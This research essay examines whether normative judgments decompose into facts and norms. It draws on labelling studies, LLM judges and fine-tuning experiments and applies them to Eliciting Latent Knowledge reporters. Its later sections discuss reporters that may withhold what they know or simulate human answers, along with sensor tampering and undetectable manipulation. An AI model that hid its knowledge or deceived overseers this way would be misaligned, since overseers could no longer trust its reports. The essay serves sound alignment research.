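Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against violation labels for new objects. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise (wrong labels) to the training data, or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

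A reporter could fail with either kind of label. If it was trained on factual labels, a user who applied the dress code to its answers would find more people in violation than its trainers would. A reporter trained on the features that people mark to justify a verdict might answer that a short skirt isn't short, because its trainers would have let the skirt pass.

### Does the judgment really resist decomposition?

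The researchers conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". Their results show only that people's verdicts don't match one particular recombination of yes-or-no answers, which could happen without any deep difference between facts and norms.

One possible problem is the rule that any single "yes" counts as a violation. Suppose an outfit has three features that are each nearly acceptable, and a different 10% of people answer "yes" to each. Then 30% have reported a violation, though only 10% said "yes" to any one feature. In an experiment with an AI judge, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) kept the checklist answers fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. When a report had to pass every item, 5.6% of correct reports passed, and when it could fail one item, 69.4% did. The combination rule can't fully explain the dress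 code result, though, because the answers about single features also shifted.

The other problem is that a "yes" doesn't record how close the decision was. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may give close cases the benefit of the doubt, because a mistaken finding of violation may harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes a meal.

We can write this as a threshold. Let p be how probable a labeller thinks it is that a meal has a high sugar content, *a* the cost of a false accusation and *m* the cost of missing a real violation. Answering "violation" has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)*a* is less than p*m*, which means when

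p > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. In the second case, a labeller who is 60% sure that the meal has a high sugar content would say that it does, but also that it doesn't violate the policy, without changing her mind about the meal.

If this is right, the judgment does decompose, and a reporter could state both parts. In the notation of the guard's story, p belongs to d, the descriptive facts as the labeller sees them, and the ratio of *a* to *m* belongs to v. The if-then procedure failed because it discarded p and treated everyone's threshold as the same.

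A weakness of the threshold explanation is that the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for what people wore or wrote, where a false accusation seems most harmful. But the photos of meals and dogs might just have included more close cases.

People may also have considered what each code was for. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people stories about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, introduced to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A quiet service dog breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both text and purpose affected whether people said someone had broken the rule. The language models in the study showed the same pattern, including on stories written after their training. A labeller who has the purpose of a school meal policy in mind might therefore pass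 a meal with a small piece of fried fish and a large salad. This would also be a decomposition, with the purpose as an extra item.

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the labelling study, said in an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective* that the two questions probably trigger different decision-making processes, but added that the study didn't test this.

### Data that would separate the explanations

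A higher threshold makes people less willing to call any skirt short, but it shouldn't change which of two skirts they call short more often. The existing labels could be used to roughly test this. Among outfits with only one doubtful feature, those with more factual "yes" answers should also have more violation labels, apart from chance. If many pairs of outfits clearly ranked in opposite orders on the two kinds of label, a higher threshold alone couldn't explain the gap.

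The swaps might also have a pattern. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found one by comparing AI and human labels on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, which also supplied the Comment setting. Of the comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flags more comments overall, but AI models were also responding to different evidence than the human raters. When Yue let seven models flag only as many comments as the human raters did, all of them still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The same method would work on the dress code. Researchers could choose cut-offs that make both groups report equally many violations, then look at what the remaining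 disagreements have in common.

A more precise test comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label posts for bullying. It assumes that the evidence in acceptable and unacceptable posts follows two overlapping bell curves. The threshold t and the distance d′ between the curves then follow from the two error rates:

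t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose factual labellers wrongly flag 31% of acceptable outfits and miss 31% of unacceptable ones, which gives a threshold t = 0.5 and d′ = 1. If violation labellers wrongly flag 16% and miss 50%, t rises to 1 and d′ stays at 1, so only the threshold has moved. If they instead wrongly flag 16% and miss 31%, d′ rises to 1.5, so they must be using better evidence.

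The calculation requires a correct answer for every outfit. *Fairness On The Ground* takes this answer from an expert on the policy, but the expert also has to apply their own threshold when judging whether a skirt is too short. A dress code that gave a limit in centimetres would avoid this problem.

Researchers could also vary how much harm a wrong label would do. If people give the benefit of the doubt because accusations do harm, the gap should grow when a violation means expulsion and shrink when it means a friendly reminder. It might even reverse for an aggressive dog in a building full of toddlers, where missing a violation could do more harm than a false accusation. The gap could also change with the penalty if the two groups of labellers used different decision processes, so researchers should tell the factual labellers about the penalties too. If their answers then matched the violation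 labels, the threshold explanation would look much stronger.

To test whether people consider a rule's purpose when they judge violations, we need objects that follow the written rules but defeat their purpose, such as a school lunch with plenty of fruit, no fried food, little sugar and a glass of dry wine. People who consider the purpose may label this lunch a violation, which a higher threshold can't explain. Balagopalan and colleagues selected objects that arguably had a forbidden feature, so their data probably contain few such cases.

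### Doubt that more knowledge removes, and doubt that it doesn't

The reason labellers hesitate also matters for a reporter. Some hesitate because a photo doesn't show how much sugar is in a meal. A predictor that had modelled the recipe could determine the amount, so p would be close to 0 or 1 and the threshold would no longer matter.

Others hesitate because nobody has said how many grams count as "high", and knowing the exact amount doesn't help them. Trainers who understood everything about the meal might still use a threshold of 25 grams when describing it and 40 grams when enforcing the policy. Their endorsed answer to "Is the sugar content high?" would then depend on why someone was asking.

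For a meal between those limits, an itemised report might read: "The meal contains 30 grams of sugar. The policy forbids a high sugar content but gives no limit. People describing such a meal usually call its sugar content high, but people enforcing the policy usually allow the meal." Only the first sentence doesn't depend on how much sugar anyone considers high.

### Personal beliefs and written guidelines

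A more detailed policy would leave less room for such differences. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels when people disagree. In descriptive labelling, labellers give their own beliefs, and disagreement counts as information. In prescriptive labelling, they all apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and disagreement counts as a sign that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear.

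They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Giving people a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. The school meal policy was also short and did not define words such as "high" and "significant", so some of its gap may come from vague wording.

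Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently from Balagopalan and colleagues. For Röttger and colleagues, a descriptive label can be full of moral judgment, as long as the judgment is the labeller's own. Balagopalan and colleagues use the word for labels about features, and they count both of Röttger's kinds as descriptive because in neither case are labellers asked directly whether a post breaks a policy. "Meets the criteria for hate speech" is only slightly different from "violates the hate speech policy", but the second wording may be what makes people start to worry about accusing someone. If both groups in the dress code study had guidelines as detailed as Röttger's, we could see whether the gap remains when the wording is precise.

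High agreement also doesn't make a label free of values, since detailed guidelines specify which values everyone should apply. The advantage of these guidelines for ELK is that a reporter can cite them, so a user can see which ones an answer relies on and reject them.

### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the dress code study, and labelling has changed a great deal since that work took place between 2020 and 2022. Google's Perspective API, which detects toxic comments, is one system that Balagopalan and colleagues criticised for using factual labels to enforce rules. It closes at the end of 2026, and Yue expects large language models to take over its role in research.

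Some projects that still rely on human labelers use prescriptive methods. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators applied a coding scheme based on Twitter's policy. *PAM* (2025) had people rate directly how well AI responses complied with a policy, but in the pilot, raters tended to confuse compliance with general quality. Asking directly about violations, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend, can therefore bring in judgments unrelated to the rule.

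AI labellers don't simply apply a written standard either. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine language models on several collections of comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful speech. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. When the researchers supplied a definition from the wrong collection, the labels moved towards it, but the models reported the same confidence as before. A reporter could therefore name one standard while partly applying another, and we couldn't detect this from its stated confidence.

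*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that when a policy changed from strict to lenient, AI judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as if their threshold had moved. Moving an exception to another place in the policy, which shouldn't affect verdicts, also changed 6% to 9% of them.

AI evaluation has moved towards the kind of decomposition that Balagopalan and colleagues warned about. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a shift from single overall scores to rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges normally assess one criterion at a time so that an overall impression doesn't affect each answer. The same precaution would suit the dress code, where a verdict may have affected what people said about the skirt.

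Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't reliably make it more accurate, even when no norm is involved. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared ways for LLM judges to check whether reference material supports an answer. On one dataset, judging the answer as a whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking its parts. On another, checking the parts was at least as accurate for every judge. So if judgments of the parts don't match the judgment of the whole, that is weak evidence that values caused the mismatch, and a plan to train a reporter on smaller questions would have to test how it combines the answers.

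*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each example as well as the label they chose. Such training data would come close to what an itemised report needs, since it links each verdict to a standard. It would still need the grams of sugar, or at least how sure the labeller was, because "violates the sugar rule" doesn't show how close the decision was.

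## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A reporter that copied its trainers' use of "intentionally" would rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. Nobody has built an ELK reporter to test this on, but language models go through similar training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If models pick up moral judgments from human answers, those judgments should show up more strongly after fine-tuning.

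The comparison is indirect, because a language model doesn't read the internal state of a separate predictor. It also has no more information about the events in a short story than a person who has read it, so a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers to questions about the story. Tests with stories can show whether norms affect a model's answers, but not whether the model would report something that people couldn't see.

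### Eighty side effects

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the same models on 80 short stories. Half of the stories have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care at all about this. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

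The researchers collected 283 ratings of each story from each model, with some randomness in how the model chose its answers. They then subtracted the average rating for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones:

| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
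| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap grew in all six models. In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, averaging 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this only as a rough reference point, partly because repeated ratings from one model are not like ratings from independent people. The human sample is also small. Still, the gap for Gemma-2-27B is nearly twice the human one. If that difference is real, the model is wrong even on the competence account, because it exaggerates a distinction that people make.

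These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The largest Gemma has the largest gap, but three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend. Still, these results give no reason to expect the effect to disappear as models improve.

The results also don't show which part of fine-tuning matters. Developers usually train models on both example answers and people's preferences between answers, and Raimondi and colleagues leave separating the two to future work. Training on preferences might have introduced the asymmetry, or practice at answering questions might have brought out a pattern the model had already learned from human writing. The second possibility is closer to the explanation the researchers favour.

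### Swapping in the pretrained model's state

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the asymmetry without retraining the models. Their method, layer patching, relies on the fact that a language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer reads the model's current internal state, adds something to it and passes it on. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same layers in the same order, so a state from one will fit into the other. For each layer, the procedure is:

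1. Give the same story to both versions.
2. Record the pretrained model's state after the chosen layer.
3. Put this state into the fine-tuned model in place of its own state after that layer.
4. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation and produce a rating.
5. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the gap between harm and help.

At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 for Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 for Gemma-2-9B.

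Replacing the state after one layer also replaces the work of every layer before it, so this does not amount to repairing a single faulty layer. If the pretrained model's state is substituted after layer 11, for example, the first 11 layers of the fine-tuned model no longer affect the answer. The patched model combines the early layers of the pretrained model with the later layers of the fine-tuned one.

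To check that patching didn't damage the models' other abilities, the researchers ran four standard benchmarks. They patched Llama at layer 11, Mistral at layer 15 and Gemma at layer 19. On average, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. These averages hide larger changes on two of the tests. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions:

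| Accuracy (%) | Pretrained | Patched | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.4 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5 | 59.3 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 69.0 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 55.4 | 60.2 |

On MMLU, patching moved every model most of the way back to its pretrained score. This was an improvement for Mistral, but Mistral also lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA. A reporter with these changes would be worse overall, because it would use "intentionally" more evenly but repeat more falsehoods.

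### What a gap of zero can hide

Removing the asymmetry is not yet evidence that the model represents the descriptive facts separately, because a model that answered "5" to every question would also have a gap of zero. Raimondi and colleagues report the smallest gap for each patched model but not the average ratings behind it, so the patched models might be rating every story alike.

The pretrained models had no training in following instructions, and the prompt contained no worked examples, so they may have been choosing ratings more or less at random. Choosing whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give an average of 5 for both kinds of story, and pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.59 and 5.35. Fine-tuning also raised the ratings for *helpful* side effects in five of the six models, which suggests that it changed how they used the scale in general. A small gap before fine-tuning could therefore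 mean that a model judged intention without regard to morality, or that it barely judged intention at all.

The patched gaps are also suspiciously small. Patched Llama's gap is 0.00, compared with 0.24 for the pretrained version, and patched Gemma's is 0.03, compared with 0.51. It would be strange for a hybrid to be less biased than both of the models it came from. One explanation is that the table gives the best result among Llama's 32 layers, and with that many attempts, one gap may be near zero partly by luck. Choosing the layer on half of the stories and measuring the gap on the other half would have tested this. Another possibility is that the later layers couldn't process an unfamiliar state properly and gave less informative ratings.

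As a second line of evidence, Raimondi and colleagues compared the models' internal states for harmful and helpful stories. They found clear differences in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models but very small ones in the pretrained models. However, they measured the state at the last piece of the prompt, just before the model produces its rating. A model that is about to rate two stories differently must have different states for them at some point beforehand. The comparison helps locate the difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from a moral distortion or from an accurate understanding that one story is about killing babies and the other isn't.

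### An experiment that could find a descriptive representation

A better test would include stories in which the answer *should* vary for descriptive reasons. Suppose Bill wants to kill the babies in one story and has no idea that the gadget is dangerous in another. The ratings below are invented, but they show how two models with the same gap could differ:

| Story | Model that answers everything alike | Model that ignores only the norm |
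|---|---|---|
| Harm is the goal | 5 | 10 |
| Harm is a foreseen side effect | 5 | 4 |
| Help is a foreseen side effect | 5 | 4 |
| Harm is an accident | 5 | 0 |

Both have a gap of zero between the two foreseen side effects, but only the second helps someone who wants to know what Bill foresaw and wanted.

The stories should also vary the norm without changing the event. Killing babies and curing them are different events, so a model has descriptive reasons to represent them differently. The stories could instead describe a factory owner who knows that a new process will turn the river blue, and doesn't care. In one version, the townspeople consider a blue river a disgrace, and in the other, they consider it a blessing. The owner knows the local view in both. Researchers could combine each norm with each level of knowledge and each goal.

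Researchers would first need to confirm that the pretrained model can do the task, perhaps with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model should rate goals high and accidents low before anyone interprets its ratings of side effects.

The researchers could next train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's internal state, to detect whether the owner foresaw the blue river. They would train the probe only on stories from the town that hates the blue river, then test it on stories from the town that loves it. If the probe worked equally well on both, the model would represent what the owner foresaw in a way that doesn't depend on whether the result is good or bad.

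A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the last step would be to intervene on the model's state. Researchers could replace only the part that represents the town's view. If the descriptive facts have their own representation, the rating for "intentionally" should change, while answers about what the engineers told the owner and what he was trying to achieve should stay the same. Changing the representation of what the owner foresaw should then affect answers about his knowledge but not those about the town's view. If both interventions worked, a reporter could read the descriptive facts and the town's view separately, as an itemised report requires. This wouldn't settle whether the norm belongs in the meaning of "intentionally".

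The closest work to this experiment is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026). They asked language models how much responsibility or blame each person in a story deserved. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike but lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Unlike the general, the platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning inside one of them, and chooses it anyway.

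Yu and colleagues trained probes on five models to detect five features of a person's situation, including whether the person acted deliberately, could foresee the outcome and had a duty to prevent it. For the controlled stories, they tested each probe on a type of scenario it hadn't seen in training. The probes detected deliberate action and duty most accurately, at close to 90% in the better models, compared with 50% for guessing, and were less accurate on foresight.

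The researchers then pushed each model's state in the direction a probe had found, after removing what that direction shared with the other features. Strengthening "duty" should raise the responsibility or blame the model assigns, and weakening "duty" should lower it. For duty and deliberate action, the expected changes occurred reliably in the later-middle layers of all five models, and more often than with a random direction or one from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

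A norm and a descriptive fact can thus have partly separate representations in the same model, which is encouraging for itemised reports. But responsibility and blame are openly normative, so duty's effect on them is unsurprising. Yu and colleagues also use "intention" for whether the person meant to perform the *action*. The chairman meant to start his program in both stories, so intention in this sense can't explain why people judge the harm and the help differently. The researchers also didn't test whether changing a model's representation of duty would leave its answers about foresight unchanged.

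### "Likely" and "should"

A model could also confuse facts with norms when the question makes clear which one the user wants. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each describes two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. The model answers one version of the question about which person is *likely* to get the better outcome and another about which person *should* get it.

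For one technician job, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the white candidate and cited evidence of discrimination. When asked who should get the interview, it chose the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates as equal in both cases.

The benchmark's main score compares how often a model treats the two people equally under each question:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

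Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal answers to 79% of the "should" questions and about 24% of the "likely" questions, for a separation of +0.55. Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored lowest of the six models, at −0.14.

Part of that negative score comes from the wording. In 255 scenarios, mostly about hiring and housing, the "should" question also includes an instruction to select one candidate, which discourages equal answers. Without this instruction, GPT-5.5 scored +0.02. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing even a single word, such as "should" or "likely", shifted a model's average by up to 0.46 and changed the ranking, but no model's average changed sign.

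A score near zero would be a problem for a reporter if it meant that users who asked what an employer will do were told what the employer ought to do. However, the score doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. A model that predicted discrimination everywhere would get the same credit as one that predicted it accurately, and a model that made no prediction would lose credit even if caution was reasonable. To test a reporter, researchers would need cases with known outcomes.

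The direction of the models' choices also needs careful interpretation, because all six tended to favour the candidate listed first when the "should" question forced a choice. In the main experiment, that was always the more privileged candidate. Reversing the order showed that Sonnet's apparent preference for privileged candidates in hiring was a preference for whoever was listed first.

An earlier experiment suggests that values influence answers to vague questions more than answers to precise ones. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours a week 100 people spent on it. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and in another, it was unhealthy. GPT-4 gave roughly the correct average in both versions when asked for it, but when asked for the first number that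 came to mind, it gave numbers closer to the ideal.

The results for real activities are less convincing. GPT-4's answers were on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, but it gave small numbers for nearly everything, including an average of 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal number of lies or parking tickets is zero, so a tendency to give small numbers would produce much of this pattern.

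Questions that use "caused" or "intentionally" are harder than either test, because they contain no word like "should" or "ideal" to indicate that a norm is involved. A model that perfectly separates "likely" from "should" could still change its answer about who caused an accident depending on whether someone broke a rule.

### Do models respond to norms as people do?

Nie, Zhang and colleagues' *MoCa* (2023) was the first large comparison of models and people on such questions. They took 144 stories about causes from 20 psychology papers, collected 25 human answers to each, and measured how much each feature of a story changed the answers. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Abnormality had a larger effect on the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model also gave more weight to what usually happens than to what the rules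 allow, while people did the opposite.

Two years later, in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the questions about causes correctly, and some of its mistakes still came from overlooking how norms affect people's answers. It did worst on stories labelled ambiguous, getting 44 of 45 wrong. A reporter with this fault would give users a firm answer about a cause when the right answer was that the case is unclear.

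Training on human text and preferences doesn't carry every human error into a model, so the side-effect effect needs its own explanation. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested causal reasoning in cases that don't involve moral norms. Suppose either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. Someone who sees a wet lawn and then learns that it rained should become less confident that the sprinkler was on. People make this adjustment only weakly, but most of the models made it strongly. They also treated independent causes as independent, which people often fail to do.

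Newer results on the chairman story are also more mixed than the fine-tuned models' ratings suggest. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) repeated 12 well-known experiments, including Knobe's stories about the chairman and the lieutenant, on ten recent models. Its main score estimates the probability that the human and model data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. This score averaged 0.40 overall and 0.46 for the four social psychology experiments, one of which was Knobe's. The models usually recognised the famous experiments, so remembering a result was evidently not enough to reproduce it.

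Nine of the ten models also scored higher when Liu and colleagues assigned them an age, gender and education typical of the original participants. Anyone building a reporter that simulates people would likewise have to choose whom to simulate. Even if the reporter agreed with people on one version of a story, it might not agree with them on the next. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that models that match people on a basic moral dilemma don't necessarily change their answers as people do when the context changes.

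### Working out the facts and the norm before answering

In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) had models work out descriptive facts and norms separately before answering. In one of their stories, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets one. Kate from Human Resources notices and knows how to oil the machine, but isn't responsible for doing so. She leaves it alone, and the machine breaks. Most people answered that Kate caused the breakdown.

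The model first lists the events. For each one, it determines whether the event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether somebody knowingly let a foreseeable harm happen. A fixed rule combines these findings into "yes" or "no". Kate broke no norm, but she acted knowingly, so the rule gives "yes".

On 1,093 stories, finding the separate facts and then combining them with a rule raised GPT-4's agreement with the reference answers from 64% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 59% to 68%. Finding the facts helped very little without the rule. When GPT-4o had the list of findings but reached its own conclusion, its accuracy was 58%.

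Part of the improvement comes from how the test was built. GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories as variations on existing ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked that their rule gave the reference answer for each one when given the correct findings. The rule can therefore fail on those stories only when a model gets a finding wrong. The method also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67% to 76% on the original 187 human-labelled stories, which include questions about intention, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the generated stories.

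The rule also seems to be wrong in a case where people's answers are known. If two simultaneous events were each enough to produce the outcome, the rule selects the one with more responsibility, based on norms and intentions, so it would favour the person who broke a norm. But in the motion detector experiment and others like it, people rated that person as *less* of a cause when either person's action was enough. A reporter that gave only the rule's final answer would hide this mistake. If the reporter also gave its findings about what each person did and which norm they broke, a user could keep those findings and replace the rule.

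## Limiting the reporter to unambiguous questions: the diamond and the mirror-imaged dog

Developers could try to keep norms out of a reporter's answers by choosing its questions carefully. People's values affect how they use "caused" and "intentionally", but seem to have little to do with whether a diamond is in a room. In narrow ELK, Christiano and colleagues stick to questions like the one about the diamond. When even a simple question has no clear answer, they ask how the situation came about.

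### What counts as a failure

In narrow ELK, a training method fails only if the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. Anyone claiming such a failure must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

The question should be about something concrete, and the situation should be a central example of what the question asks about, so that a wrong answer is clearly wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away has clearly robbed the vault. It is less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one over many years, has robbed it. Christiano and colleagues would not count either answer to the second case against a reporter.

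They think that solving this limited problem may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, those people can decide later what they ultimately want. If a forecast leaves it unclear whether the people in it are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject the plan without settling what "healthy" means.

They also sketch how someone could guide an AI system without asking it what is good. A woman chooses which possible version of herself should make tomorrow's decisions. She might prefer the one who got dinner to the one who missed it. The version she chooses then picks the next, and so on. Her distant successors may have the concepts to decide, for example, whether an alien form of life matters morally. The reporter only has to tell each of them what would happen to the versions she is choosing between.

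### Asking how it came to look that way

Suppose a visitor asks whether she is sitting on the same chair as a minute ago. The AI system may represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds to one lasting chair. Christiano and colleagues still want it to answer "yes". In the visitor's picture of the world, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it.

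If someone secretly replaced the chair with an identical one at 7:05, that explanation is false. The chair looks the same because someone picked a replacement that matched. If they instead replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say nothing had happened to it. The reporter can leave open whether it is the same chair and still distinguish the two histories.

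Their strawberry example applies the same idea several times. An AI system has to put a strawberry on a plate, and it might build one from scratch. Nobody has specified which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer. The questions then go backwards:

1. Why is there a strawberry-like object on the plate? Either someone picked it from a strawberry plant, or it came about in some very unusual way.
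2. If someone picked it, why did the plant have the properties of a strawberry plant? Either it grew from the seed of another strawberry plant, or something unusual happened.
3. The questions continue until they reach a plant that existed before the AI system did anything strange, and everyone agrees that this was a strawberry plant.

The method needs no definition of "strawberry". It rejects even a good strawberry that the system built from scratch, which is a reasonable drawback if the aim is to avoid being fooled.

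In the third example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". If tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, the reporter may still call it random, because people have no more detailed explanation that the machines would make false. But when Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people do have such an explanation, which is that he knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that knew the answer and produced "Paris" itself, it is wrong to say that he gave that answer because he learned it at school.

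The Bob example also shows that narrow ELK can separate histories that people understand from everything else, but can't separate random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement that makes a viewer devote her life to paperclips five years later. She would notice nothing wrong at any point, so no straightforward question would reveal the manipulation. They hope to deal with this separately, by comparing the viewer with other possible versions of herself who saw different advertisements and seeing that almost none of them care about paperclips.

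### Confident answers that depend on a norm

Christiano and colleagues count a question as in scope if its right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The chairman experiments show that an unambiguous answer can still depend on a norm. In the German survey, more than nine in ten readers of each story agreed on the answer, so a developer who kept only questions with that much agreement would keep the questions about both stories.

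Agreement is the wrong test because people who share a norm will agree on answers that depend on it. The test would also exclude some questions that involve no norm, such as whether a greenish-blue car is blue.

A better filter would change the norm while holding the facts fixed, then check whether the answer changes. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to do this without asking people about every case. They propose that one sign a model understands a question is that it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case. Such a model could predict people's answers about the guard if he had been ordered to shut the door and if he had been ordered to leave it open. If the two predictions differed, the developer would know that the question was value-laden, however sure people were of each answer. This wouldn't show whether the norm was part of the meaning of "cause",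 but the reporter could warn users that the norm affected people's answers.

The guard may fall outside narrow ELK for another reason. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model knows a better answer than the one it gives, including that the fact in question has observable effects and that the model's best prediction would have been very different if the fact had been different. Whether the diamond is in the vault easily meets both conditions, because a predictor that gets this wrong will eventually predict the wrong video.

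The guard's orders don't pass as easily. If he behaves the same way whatever they are, they don't affect the forecast of the theft, and the predictor may never have worked them out. On the competence account, the reporter then lacks something it needs to answer correctly but isn't hiding anything. Christiano and colleagues don't treat any item on the list as necessary for knowledge. Still, a reporter could meet the narrow ELK standard while regularly giving answers about causes that most people would reject.

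Christiano and colleagues make a similar point with miasma, the bad air that people once thought caused diseases such as flu. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people questioning the reporter can explain this only by miasma. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real links the illnesses and "miasma" is the questioners' word for it. If someone had instead poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should not call it miasma, even though the pattern of illness would look the same.

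If we treat "cause" this way, it refers to whatever real connection lies behind the patterns people notice. For the missing pens, the connection is that the shortage depended on both people. The rule against professors taking pens does not help explain how many were left. The miasma example thus seems to favour a reporter that leaves the norm out, but it was not meant to settle the question. Christiano and colleagues consider miasma too vague an idea to test a reporter fairly.

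### Does asking "why" bring the norm back?

The appeal to history relies on words that have already created problems. Asking why something looks safe means asking what causes it to look safe. Christiano and colleagues also write that sensor tampering and similar deceptions "break the normal causal structure of the world", and "normal" can mean either common or permitted.

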